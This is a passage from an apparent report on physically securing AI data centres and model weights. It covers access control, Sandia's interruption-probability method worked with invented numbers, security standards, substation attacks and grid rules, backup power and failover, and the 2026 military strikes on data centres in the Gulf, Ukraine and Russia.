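The Security Industry Association's principles include "proportionate" friction because too little creates risk and too much can slow down essential work, according to Data Centre Review's *Security Industry Association publishes data centre security principles guide*.

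At the computing hall, the main aim is to control and record who enters. A common device is the access control vestibule, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. It stops people from following a colleague through on one badge. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, would require vestibules at every entrance and exit of the most sensitive areas, and at least two authorised people in those areas whenever they are occupied. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* suggests keeping cooling and power equipment outside the hall, so that the technicians who service it rarely need to go in. NPSA also suggests that visitors to sensitive areas hand in their phones.

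Too many people may have good reasons to enter the hall. Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson (2026) in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If technicians have to replace every failed part immediately, they will soon resent the vestibule and the escorts. An operator could save up the repairs for a few scheduled visits a week, but some expensive chips would sit idle between visits.

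Racks are the last layer of protection. Locks and cages separate customers' machines, which matters in a shared hall where strangers work near each other's equipment. NPSA also advises operators to leave racks unlabelled and inspect them regularly for tampering. Rack locks add little protection if every technician carries the same key. An alarm at the rack comes too late to stop an arsonist, who has almost finished by then, but it may still catch a thief, who has to get the copied model weights out.

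### Calculating whether responders arrive in time

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described Sandia's method, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) sets it out in an appendix, *EASI Model*. The result is the chance of interruption, which is the probability that responders arrive before the attacker finishes. A simplified version has five steps:

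1. List what the attacker has to do to reach and damage the target, and how long each task takes.
2. For each place where a sensor could notice the attacker, estimate the probability that it does and that a guard confirms the alarm.
3. Multiply this by the probability that the message reaches the responders.
4. Add up the time the attacker still needs after that alarm. If it is shorter than the response time, ignore the alarm, because the responders would arrive too late.
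5. For the alarms that remain, multiply together the probabilities that each one fails, and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder must cross a fence and then get through a door. The fence detects the intruder with probability 0.6, leaving 480 seconds before the attack succeeds. The door detects the intruder with probability 0.9, leaving 240 seconds. Each alarm reaches the guards with probability 0.95, and the guards need 360 seconds to arrive.

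The door's much better detection makes no difference to the result, because guards who set out when the door alarm sounds arrive two minutes too late. Only detection at the fence gives them enough time, so the chance of interruption is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

Now suppose the company adds 150 seconds of delay inside the door, for example with a second barrier in front of the computing hall. An alarm at the fence then leaves 630 seconds for the response and an alarm at the door leaves 390, so both come early enough. The fence alarm fails with probability 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, and the door alarm with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.145. Both fail with probability 0.43 × 0.145, or about 0.06, so the chance of interruption rises to about 0.94.

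Other changes to the same site show where money would be well spent:

| Change to the original site | Alarms that count | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fence | 0.57 |
| A perfect sensor at the door | Fence | 0.57 |
| 150 seconds more delay between the fence and the door | Fence | 0.57 |
| Fence detection of 0.9 instead of 0.6 | Fence | 0.86 |
| 150 seconds more delay inside the door | Both | 0.94 |
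| Guards who need 200 seconds instead of 360 | Both | 0.94 |
| Police who need 15 minutes, and no guards | Neither | 0 |

In this simple version, a better door sensor would not help, because an alarm at the door leaves too little time to respond. A manager who had just seen the door alarm fail to stop an intruder might still buy one. Extra delay between the fence and the door would not help either, because an alarm at the fence already leaves enough time, and the added delay would come before the door alarm goes off.

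The critical detection point is the last point on an attacker's path where detection still leaves guards enough time to interrupt the attack. *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise about a fictional nuclear site, shows how this point moves. The chance that guards interrupt the attack starts at 0.54. It rises to 0.88 when they need 90 seconds to respond instead of 146, because an alarm further along the path now comes early enough. Two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence after that leaves it at 0.99.

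How long responders have to stop an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. In the exercise, a saboteur finishes at the target, but a thief must also leave the site, so barriers and searches on the way out add delay. This helps against someone carrying a storage device full of model weights, but not against someone who can send the weights over a network.

The military handbook uses a simpler rule, that the total delay after the first point of detection should equal the guards' response time. The invented site passes this test even before the improvement, because detection at the fence leaves 480 seconds of delay and the guards need 360. But the chance of interruption is only 0.57, because the fence sensors sometimes miss people. The rule doesn't account for these misses, so it is better used as a minimum than as a target.

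### Where the calculation can mislead

Step 5 assumes that the alarms are independent, meaning that a failure at the fence doesn't make a failure at the door more likely. Real alarms often share a cause of failure. A storm may set off so many sensors that the guards stop checking them, or one power fault may disable both alarms. Suppose both alarms are sent over a single radio link that fails 5% of the time. The chance of interruption at the improved site is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.91 instead of 0.94, which means about 40% more attacks succeed. Separate cables, different types of sensor and a second person who can raise the alarm make the assumption more realistic.

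The times are also uncertain. Sandia's full method uses a standard deviation for each time, which in *Path Analysis* is about 30% of the average. If the response time and the time left after each alarm at the invented site vary by the same proportion and follow a bell curve, the chance of interruption falls from 0.57 to about 0.49 at the original site and from 0.94 to about 0.72 at the improved site. The improved site loses more because its door alarm leaves only 30 seconds to spare, so guards who are slightly late miss the attacker. Another 150 seconds of delay inside the door would raise its chance of interruption to about 0.84. Sandia's later *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022) describes a way to express delay as a range of probabilities.

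Each calculation covers a single path, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*. Analysts can examine every path at a simple site, but they need software to find the weakest one at a complicated site. Sandia's training tool for this is *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*. If the chance of interruption is 0.94 through the main door but 0.5 through the loading dock, the site should plan on 0.5, because a careful attacker will prefer the dock.

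Guards who arrive in time may still lose. If they defeat the attacker 80% of the time in the invented case, the improved site stops about 75% of attacks, not 94%. The method also counts each attack as either stopped or successful, although an arsonist interrupted halfway may already have destroyed a row of racks. It works best for intruders who have to cross the layers one after another. It works less well for an insider with a valid badge, who may trip no alarm, or for a drone, which can fly over most of the barriers.

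Many data centres would have a much lower chance of interrupting an attack than 0.57, because they rely on the police. If officers need 15 minutes (900 seconds) to arrive, neither alarm at the invented site leaves them enough time, even after the improvement, so the chance of interruption is zero. The police might still arrest the attacker on the way out or help the injured, but they would not prevent the loss.

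Such a site would need 270 seconds more delay inside the door for the fence alarm to give responders enough time, and 510 seconds more for both alarms to do so. Adding that much delay may be feasible around one small room that holds the model weights, but it's much less likely to be feasible around a whole campus. Buying more cameras would not change the result, so a site that can't add the delay needs its own guards or a plan to recover.

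The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. An operator can measure response times in drills, but few will have tested their fence often enough to know whether it detects 60% or 80% of intruders. The calculation is more reliable for comparing two designs for the same site than for promising a customer that the site is 94% secure.

### What current standards require

The most detailed public standards for physical security at data centres are the European EN 50600 series and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237. Part 6 of the international series, on security systems, covers unauthorised access, intrusion, fire and other hazards inside and outside the building (ISO, 2024).

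Both series give protection classes to individual rooms or zones rather than to a whole site. An operator that advertises a "class 4 data centre" may therefore be referring to the separate classes for availability, which describe how well power, cooling and cabling survive a fault. TÜV NORD's *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* (2025), a guide from a German certification company, lists four classes for intrusion, which correspond to a European scale for how well doors, windows and walls resist a break-in. The standard assigns electrical and mechanical rooms to class 3. For many other choices, the operator selects classes based on its own risk analysis, so the result depends heavily on how honest and competent that analysis is.

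CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1:2026* (2026), a draft revision of the general part, comes close to Sandia's rule. It recommends that a barrier hold an intruder for longer than it takes to stop them, and allows designers to add up the delays from several barriers. However, the clause does not specify that the count starts at detection, so a designer who read it in isolation could count the delay from a fence that the intruder crossed before being detected. The rule is also not binding, because it uses "should", whereas requirements in EN 50600 use "shall", as TÜV NORD explains.

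Certification does not fully solve these problems, because EN 50600 has no official scheme for evaluating sites. Certifiers interpret the standard in their own ways, so their results are not comparable. TÜV NORD, which makes this point, has an interest in doing so because it offers its own catalogue of criteria. Customers should still ask what the auditor tested.

TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade body, is broader, covering power, cooling, cabling, fire protection and monitoring as well as physical security, according to TIA (2024). More than 800 data centres in over 60 countries hold certificates, TIA (2026) reported. Its four ratings, from "basic" to "fault tolerant", are named for how well a site copes with failures, not for which attackers it can stop. The association is preparing an addendum on AI for mid-2027, but describes its subjects as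 cabling, cooling and power. A high rating alone is therefore weak evidence that a site can stop intruders.

NPSA's guidance is mostly advice and questions, with no classes or certificates. The questions include whether rooms for batteries and generators are protected against sabotage, and whether the site has enough guards and engineers for a sustained response. NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* suggests that customers ask which threats the operator designed its measures to stop, in effect its design basis threat. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics predicted that experienced operators would find the guidance too general to be of much use. It is too general for a design manual, but more useful to a customer who has never inspected a data centre and needs to know what to ask. The guidance is voluntary, but the UK government's *Data centres* policy paper, updated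 in March 2026, describes plans for a legal duty on larger sites to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note by the law firm Wiley, encouraged companies to comment so that the final version would leave them enough flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable in a document that has to suit many kinds of site, but it makes it harder for customers to compare operators that follow the document.

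None of these documents covers everything an AI company needs. A company could sensibly use EN 50600 or ISO/IEC 22237 for the rooms, NPSA's questions to choose an operator, and Sandia's calculation to check whether the layers leave enough time to respond.

### The gaps at AI sites

In a February 2026 analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared data centres that have one owner and one tenant and train the most capable models with widely used standards, most of which concern information security. It stressed that these standards work well in the settings they were written for. But AI training differs from those settings in several ways, some of which affect the building.

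AI companies save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model, so that they can resume training after a failure. These copies are portable, and existing standards do not adequately cover who may access them. A room that stores checkpoints deserves the same physical protection as the computing hall, even if it looks like an ordinary room full of disks.

Stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time, so managers may hesitate when the evidence is unclear. A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who has the authority to stop a run and making sure that person is available at night.

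Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a skilled spy can sometimes use to work out secrets. Except for classified buildings, data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against this. Shielding a room is much easier during construction than afterwards, so a company that expects to need it has to decide early.

The foundation recommends taking an existing set of controls, such as NIST's for high-impact systems, and adding an "overlay" of changes for AI sites until there is a standard specifically for AI data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, calls for such a standard, which would start with current best practice and become stricter in stages. The overlay is quicker, but many of NIST's controls leave the details to the organisation, including where to put entry vestibules, so someone still has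 to specify what an AI site needs.

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to do that. Their draft, which appeared the month after the foundation's analysis, is an overlay that adapts NIST's security controls for sites that must resist the most capable states. Its building requirements draw on American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The most sensitive areas would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, sensors on every entrance, and no windows except where safety codes require them.

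The draft also takes its response times from those rules. Responders have 5 minutes where secret material lies in the open and 15 where staff have locked it in approved containers. A computer running a model cannot be locked in a safe, so presumably the five-minute limit would usually apply. A rural campus 25 minutes from the police would need its own responders to meet either limit. Guards who meet the five-minute limit could still arrive too late. At the invented site, the original door alarm leaves them only four minutes.

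The draft leaves open whether the company wants protection mainly against theft or also against sabotage, and that choice determines which construction rules apply. A company that plans only for theft could build an excellent vault for its model weights but leave the machines it needs to operate with much weaker protection.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

Most of these proposals add security to a general-purpose data centre. RAND's August 2026 design instead starts with a building that only runs trained models for users (inference). The design leaves out every feature that inference does not need, because each one could fail or help an attacker.

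The one-way links between separate groups of computers in RAND's design are data diodes, which physically prevent data from travelling back. A group that can only receive data over a link cannot leak the model through it. RAND would use formal methods for the most sensitive components and the messages between groups. These methods prove mathematically that a component does only what its specification allows. Together, these measures should make it very hard for an attacker who controls one group to reach the weights in another.

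*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer and Young (March 2026), describes the reasoning behind a similar design. Comer and Young compared the data centre to a factory and started from its goals and the losses it had to prevent. They then listed the steps it has to perform, cut as many as they could, and specified how the site's controllers should behave and what constraints the design needed. The result had fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what could enter the building, and very few people on site. Comer works at RAND, but the slides do not mention the August report, so the two designs may differ in detail.

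Having few people on site makes detection easier, because almost anyone in the computing hall outside a scheduled visit is a reason for alarm. It also leaves fewer people to put out a fire or confront an intruder. The building would still need the same delay and response as any other site, and perhaps more delay if its guards have to come from elsewhere.

Comer and Young's version runs only intermittently and tolerates delays. This would inconvenience chatbot users and could be more serious for the emergency services, one of the users RAND has in mind. A secure inference site also protects only what happens inside it, so securing the weights there achieves very little if a thief has already copied them from the ordinary data centre where the model was trained.

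### Cost and speed of construction

The most serious practical objection is that AI companies are in a hurry. If a campus cost $30 billion and lost a fifth of its value each year as better chips appeared (both figures are invented), each month of delay would waste about $500 million, which could easily be more than the price of the walls and guards. Special-purpose computers would add costs that are hard to estimate before anyone has built such a site. A company that waited for perfect security might also fall behind a less careful competitor, which would then keep the more dangerous model in a less secure building.

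Starting early also lets a laboratory raise its security faster later. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features cannot be added later at all. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years, such as construction and hardware procurement, so that a laboratory could reach the highest level of security within six months of deciding to, without operating at that level from the first day. Companies that leave these measures out now may be unable to add them at any price when a model becomes worth stealing.

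The best compromise is probably to design every new campus with the features that are hard to add later: enough distance from the road, a layout that keeps service technicians out of the computing halls, and space for vestibules and extra barriers. These cost relatively little at the design stage and need not delay the opening by much. A company can add or improve sensors, locks and guards later. It could then build one small hall to a much higher standard for the models it most needs to protect, and serve its ordinary customers from the other halls.

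## Protecting power and network links, and surviving the loss of a site

Fences, sensors and guards protect what is inside a data centre's boundary, but the site also needs electricity, network connections, water and fuel. Other companies supply most of these, through lines and pipes that run unguarded for long distances. An operator cannot protect all of these lines and pipes, but it can find out which ones the site depends on, ask their owners to protect the most important parts, and prepare to run without them or move the work elsewhere.

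### Mapping what the site depends on

Contracts do not reliably show whether a site's power or data links share infrastructure. Its two power connections may start at the same substation, and its two telecoms companies may rent fibres in the same cable. Usually only the owners of that infrastructure know this, so the site's operator has to ask each of them, normally under a non-disclosure agreement. The operator also has to restrict access to the resulting map of dependencies.

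| What the site needs | Usual owner | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Power company | Which substations could supply the site alone, and what supplies them? How long would a replacement transformer take? |
| Network connections | Telecoms companies | Do the cables share a duct, a bridge or an equipment building anywhere? |
| Cooling water | Town or water company | Do the pumps have backup power? How long would the site's own tanks last? |
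| Diesel for generators | Fuel distributor | Who else has a claim on the same tankers in a long blackout? |
| Gas for on-site power plants | Pipeline company | Does the pipeline need grid power to keep the gas moving? |

Some of these dependencies are linked. If the town's water pumps stop in a blackout, a data centre with working generators may still have to shut down because it cannot cool its chips. The map also goes out of date, since a telecoms company may move a customer's traffic to another cable without telling anyone. An operator could contractually require notice of such changes and recheck the routes every year.

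### Two attacks on American substations

In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers, the machines that change voltage, at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs cost more than $15 million. Grid operators avoided a blackout by drawing more power from plants in nearby Silicon Valley. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that no customers of the substation's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, lost power, but Wikipedia's *Metcalf sniper attack* mentions temporary outages in some neighbourhoods. The Wikipedia article also quotes Henry Waxman, then a senior member of Congress, as saying that replacing the damaged parts took weeks and that serious outages could have followed under slightly different conditions. Ten years later no one had been arrested, according to Marketplace's *Are utility companies — and the government — ready for the next attack* (2023).

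The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, on 3 December 2022 had far worse consequences for the public. Gunfire disabled two substations and forced the power company, Duke Energy, to shut down five undamaged ones, according to a statement by Jim Robb, head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. WFDD's *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting* (2022) reported that more than 45,000 customers were without power at the peak. Duke restored virtually all service by the evening of 7 December, about four days later.

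One woman died when the blackout stopped her oxygen machine, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Investigators had made no arrests by December 2026, according to WSOC TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026).

The difference was mainly due to the surrounding grid. Operators could route power around Metcalf, but Moore County had no adequate alternative. The five undamaged substations are especially relevant to data centres, because a second connection is of little use if it depends on the same equipment further up the line.

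In a more recent case, prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of causing an explosion in June 2026 at a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a data centre. The damage came to nearly $148,000, and his trial is due to start in March 2027, according to Rossmann's *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (2026). He suffered severe burns and called the emergency services himself, according to Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). The substation's connection to the data centre does not establish that the data centre was his target.

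### The grid rule that followed Metcalf

After Metcalf, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between American states, approved CIP-014, a mandatory standard written by NERC. FERC's rule approving it took effect in January 2015. The standard aims to protect the most critical parts of the grid from physical attack, according to FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014).

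The companies that own high-voltage substations first assess whether losing a particular substation could make the wider grid unstable, split it apart uncontrollably, or start a chain of failures. A party with no ties to the owner checks the result. For each site found to be critical, and for the control centre that operates it, the responsible company must assess the threats and write a security plan, which an outside party also reviews. Companies repeat the first assessment every 30 months if they found a critical site last time, and every 60 months otherwise. NERC and its regional partners audit compliance.

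Critics mainly object that the rule protects too few substations. A blackout in one county does not usually threaten the whole grid, so the rule can leave out a substation that tens of thousands of people rely on. In its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), the Secure the Grid Coalition asked FERC to widen the criteria and give NERC no more than 90 days to submit a stronger standard. FERC has rejected a call for new physical security standards, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*.

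NERC reviewed the rule at FERC's request after the Moore County attack and recommended neither wider criteria nor a minimum level of protection for every substation. Robb argued that the existing criteria already covered the sites whose loss could bring down the wider grid. He also pointed to the cost. Cameras alone can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and power companies had reported spending $10–15 million on substation security. Local conditions also differ, and some companies can restore service quickly with spare or mobile equipment.

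That is a reasonable defence of a rule meant to prevent the collapse of the grid, but it does not address the risk to a data centre, which could lose all grid power with the loss of one local substation. The cost argument is also weaker for a data centre. Fifteen million dollars is a lot for a power company with hundreds of substations, but it is about 0.05% of the estimated cost of OpenAI's campus in Abilene. An operator should therefore ask whether its substation falls under CIP-014 and, if not, what protection the owner provides.

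The review did find that companies carried out the assessments inconsistently, and sometimes without the technical studies NERC expected. A revised version, CIP-014-4, would require a documented method and studies of how the grid behaves both immediately after the loss and once it has settled. Companies would also have to consider nearby facilities when they examine an attack, which is sensible after Moore County. The criteria and the rules on security plans would stay essentially the same.

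NERC's board adopted the revision on 17 June 2026, and NERC sent it to FERC on 28 July, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, which runs Ontario's grid. FERC does not appear to have ruled on it by early December, so the older version still applies.

### Backup power and spare equipment

When grid power fails, batteries normally power a data centre for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel and cooling and don't develop a serious fault. Grid power took four days to return in Moore County and more than four after the arson in Berlin, longer than the day or two that many plans assume.

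Fuel supply becomes a serious problem at the scale of an AI campus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campus draws 100 megawatts and its generators burn a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour. It would use 600,000 litres a day, or 20 tankers of 30,000 litres each. With two days of fuel stored on site, it would need another 40 deliveries to get through a four-day blackout, while hospitals and water companies were also asking for fuel. The operator could stretch its supply by deciding in advance what to switch off. Pausing a training run and powering only storage, security and essential services might cut consumption by 90%, which would make the two-day supply last 20 days.

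If a disturbance on the grid makes several large data centres switch to backup power at the same moment, demand suddenly falls and the grid has to absorb the surplus, which can cause trouble for other users. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) describes many disconnections of this kind since 2022, which planning studies had not predicted. In April 2026 the board approved an alert telling grid companies to take essential actions on such loads. FERC then ordered NERC to write reliability rules, with a detailed workplan due by 1 March 2027, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks Associated with Integration* (2026). Operators should therefore agree with the grid company when their equipment will disconnect and how it will reconnect, rather than choosing settings that suit only their own machines.

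Generators do not replace a destroyed transformer, and large transformers can take a long time to obtain. E&E News' *Substation attack is new evidence of grid vulnerability* reported that the utility Garkane relied on a portable transformer kept for emergencies after an attack on one of its substations. The power industry has programmes for sharing spare equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*. A data centre that owns its substation should check whether a shared spare would fit, because unusual voltages or dimensions can rule it out. Robb recommends more standard designs for this reason.

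The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that repair crews also need to reach the damage quickly. But after an attack, the police will want to preserve the damaged area as a crime scene, so the operator, the power company and the police should agree beforehand who decides when repairs can start.

Network cables need separate routes from the building to different exchanges, with no shared ducts. The operator should test each route by moving real traffic onto it, since a spare connection may be too small to carry a normal day's load. The guards' alarm and telephone links also need a second route. Otherwise, a cable fault could cut off the site's customers and stop the guards from calling for help at the same time.

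### Moving the work to another site

How quickly a company can move computing work to another site depends on the type of work. The work of answering users' questions is relatively easy to move, because each request is short and any site with a copy of the model can handle it. The network can redirect new requests within minutes, although some users will lose the answer they were waiting for.

This works only if the other sites have spare capacity. If four equal sites share the work evenly and one fails, each of the other three has to take on a third more, so none can normally run above 75% of its capacity. With only two sites, the limit is 50%. Idle chips are expensive, so many companies will prefer to use them for less urgent work that can be stopped when a site fails. They could also switch users to a smaller model or limit how much each person can use.

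A large training run is much harder to move. It may need tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and few companies have another group that large sitting idle. Some companies spread a single run over several campuses, but the run then also depends on the links between them. For most others, losing the main site would mean stopping another project to free up chips, or waiting for new ones.

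Saved checkpoints limit how much work the company loses. To resume training properly, it must save the weights, the internal values that the training method uses to adjust them, and a record of which data the model has already seen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a trillion weights and a full checkpoint takes 14 bytes for each, or 14 terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could send that to another site in about 20 minutes. If the company sends a checkpoint every six hours, it would lose at most a little over six hours of training progress in a fire. If it kept all its checkpoints in the building that burned, it would lose all the progress made since the run began, which could be months of training.

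A company restarting from the checkpoint at a site with half as many chips would need roughly twice as long to finish the rest of the run. The second site also needs the training data and code, and the same protection against theft as the first. Encryption helps, but the company needs to keep a copy of the key away from the first site so that the key isn't lost with it.

### When two sites fail together

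A second site is most valuable when no single event is likely to disable both. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of two sites has a 1% chance of being lost in any year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1% of 1%, or once in 10,000 years on average.

If there is also a 0.2% yearly chance of an event that disables both sites, such as a regional blackout or a faulty update to a shared control system, the yearly chance of losing both rises to about 0.21%, or once in roughly 480 years. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. Halving each site's separate risk, or adding a third site exposed to the same event, would reduce the total only to about 0.20%. Halving the risk of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.11%.

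The figure that assumes independent losses is, if anything, too high, because two losses in the same year matter most if the second happens before the company has recovered from the first. If recovery takes a month, only about a sixth of independent double losses would overlap, whereas a shared cause takes out both sites at once.

Distance helps protect sites against storms and local blackouts, but two sites a thousand kilometres apart can still fail together if they use the same software, administrator accounts or supplier of spare parts. Neighbouring sites can also fail together, even if they are in separate buildings. NERC's *Severe Flooding Damages Transformer Substations* (2015) describes a storm that flooded two transformer stations with control equipment in their basements. The storm interrupted about 3,800 megawatts of demand, and full restoration took several days.

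Cloud companies group the data centres in a region into availability zones, which they design to fail independently. This protects against many accidents, but an attacker can deliberately target several zones, and Amazon lost several sites at once to Iranian drones in the Gulf. A company that cannot tolerate such a loss needs a copy of its systems in another region, preferably one that the same conflict would not reach.

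### What missing copies cost South Korea

These arrangements are needed more often for accidents than for attacks. Data centre fires and power failures have doubled since 2024, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, though there are also more data centres.

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving backup batteries. It destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down hundreds more. The outage affected postal banking, digital identity cards and applications for official documents. A week later, officials had restored only about a fifth of the systems, and full recovery took months.

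The worst permanent loss was an 858-terabyte shared drive on which about 125,000 civil servants kept their work, and which had no copy elsewhere. Officials said it had been too large to back up, which is hard to accept on grounds of cost. At a made-up but illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a second copy would cost about $206,000 a year, excluding the network link and the staff to run it.

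Systems that had copies still needed somewhere to run. The government had planned a backup centre in another city, but it was not ready when the fire broke out. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by saving its checkpoints at a second site without arranging any chips to load them on. The best test is to restore a real service, or restart a small part of a real training run, using only what is stored at the other site and the people who could get there.

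A fire that started in the backup batteries closed a data centre in Daejeon. Such batteries belong in a separate, fire-resistant room, away from the computers and any copies of the data.

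## Drones and missiles

In 2026 armed forces began deliberately attacking commercial data centres, first in the Gulf and then in Ukraine and Russia. Fences and guards do nothing against an attack from the air, and in most countries private operators are not allowed to shoot down drones. Operators can still shelter their staff, limit the damage and arrange for the work to continue elsewhere.

### The Gulf

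On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone that landed nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). RUSI, a British defence think tank, judges it highly likely in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. It is less clear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site or at something close to it.

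People in the UAE lost access to banking and food delivery apps. Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other regions, and its UAE sites were still not working normally on 11 March, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. In September Amazon said it could not restore the data and computing resources that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

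Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Iran also argued that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Lawfare, but no public evidence confirms this. US rules normally require military data to stay inside the United States or on US bases, and DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* includes a contractor's statement that Amazon keeps sensitive US military work inside the United States.

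American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to the digital rights group SMEX. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a strike on 11 March hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Iranian armed forces, and disrupted their pay. The same day, an outlet tied to the Revolutionary Guards listed 29 sites of seven American technology companies as targets.

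Accounts differ on how often Iran struck Bahrain that spring. Georgia Tech dates one strike on Amazon there to 1 April and reports that Iran claimed an attack on Oracle in Dubai the next day. Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July, this time saying the company provides cloud services for US military intelligence, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. In October, Iran's security chief threatened data centres and undersea cables if the fighting resumed.

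### Ukraine and Russia

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites in mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Russia described at least one of the sites as a military intelligence facility.

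On 25 September Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which said its services kept running from backup sites. A strike the next day forced another company, Cosmonova, to shut down its data centre and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reported that the September attacks cut off about 100,000 households and that companies moved data abroad. The 25 September attack killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

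Ukraine then struck Russian data centres and called the strikes retaliation. Its drones hit three sites of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, on 8, 9 and 11 October, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report. They hit a site of Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. The strikes caused lasting disruption to banking, online shopping, maps, taxis and AI chatbots, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years.

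Ukraine struck the data centres that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. One Russian activist said the strikes had set the country far behind in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that Russian AI will suffer, but expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind.

NBC News reportedly counted 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October. At least two more followed within two days: the VKontakte strike and a ballistic missile strike that destroyed a Datagroup data centre on 19 October. Datagroup said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, lists five Ukrainian data centres hit in the whole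 of October, based on reports from the Russian defence ministry. The ministry has an interest in presenting telecoms buildings as military targets. Any total also depends on whether it includes near misses and repeat strikes.

### What the damage was like

Amazon reported that the attack in the UAE caused structural damage and loss of power, and that putting out the fires caused water damage. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that a fire after the strike on Yandex's site at Sasovo forced the company to suspend operations there. Fire and water can ruin machines far from the impact, so an operator that can't stop a drone can still save equipment by containing them.

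The strikes also disabled several sites at once. Yandex had practised losing one of its six large data centres, but it lost three in four days. If the six sites were equal in size, Yandex would have had to keep half its total capacity idle to cover that loss, and a company that expects only accidents has little reason to pay for so much spare capacity.

Iran's drones damaged sites in two countries at the start of the war, so a backup in a neighbouring country was not necessarily safe. Ukraine moved important government and banking systems abroad in 2022. Russia did the opposite, partly because of Western sanctions and partly because it requires companies to store data at home. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from the Digital Economic Security Lab at Aalto University, concludes that this leaves Russia more exposed than Ukraine. The comparison is fairly persuasive, although Ukraine also had four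 years of bombardment in which to prepare.

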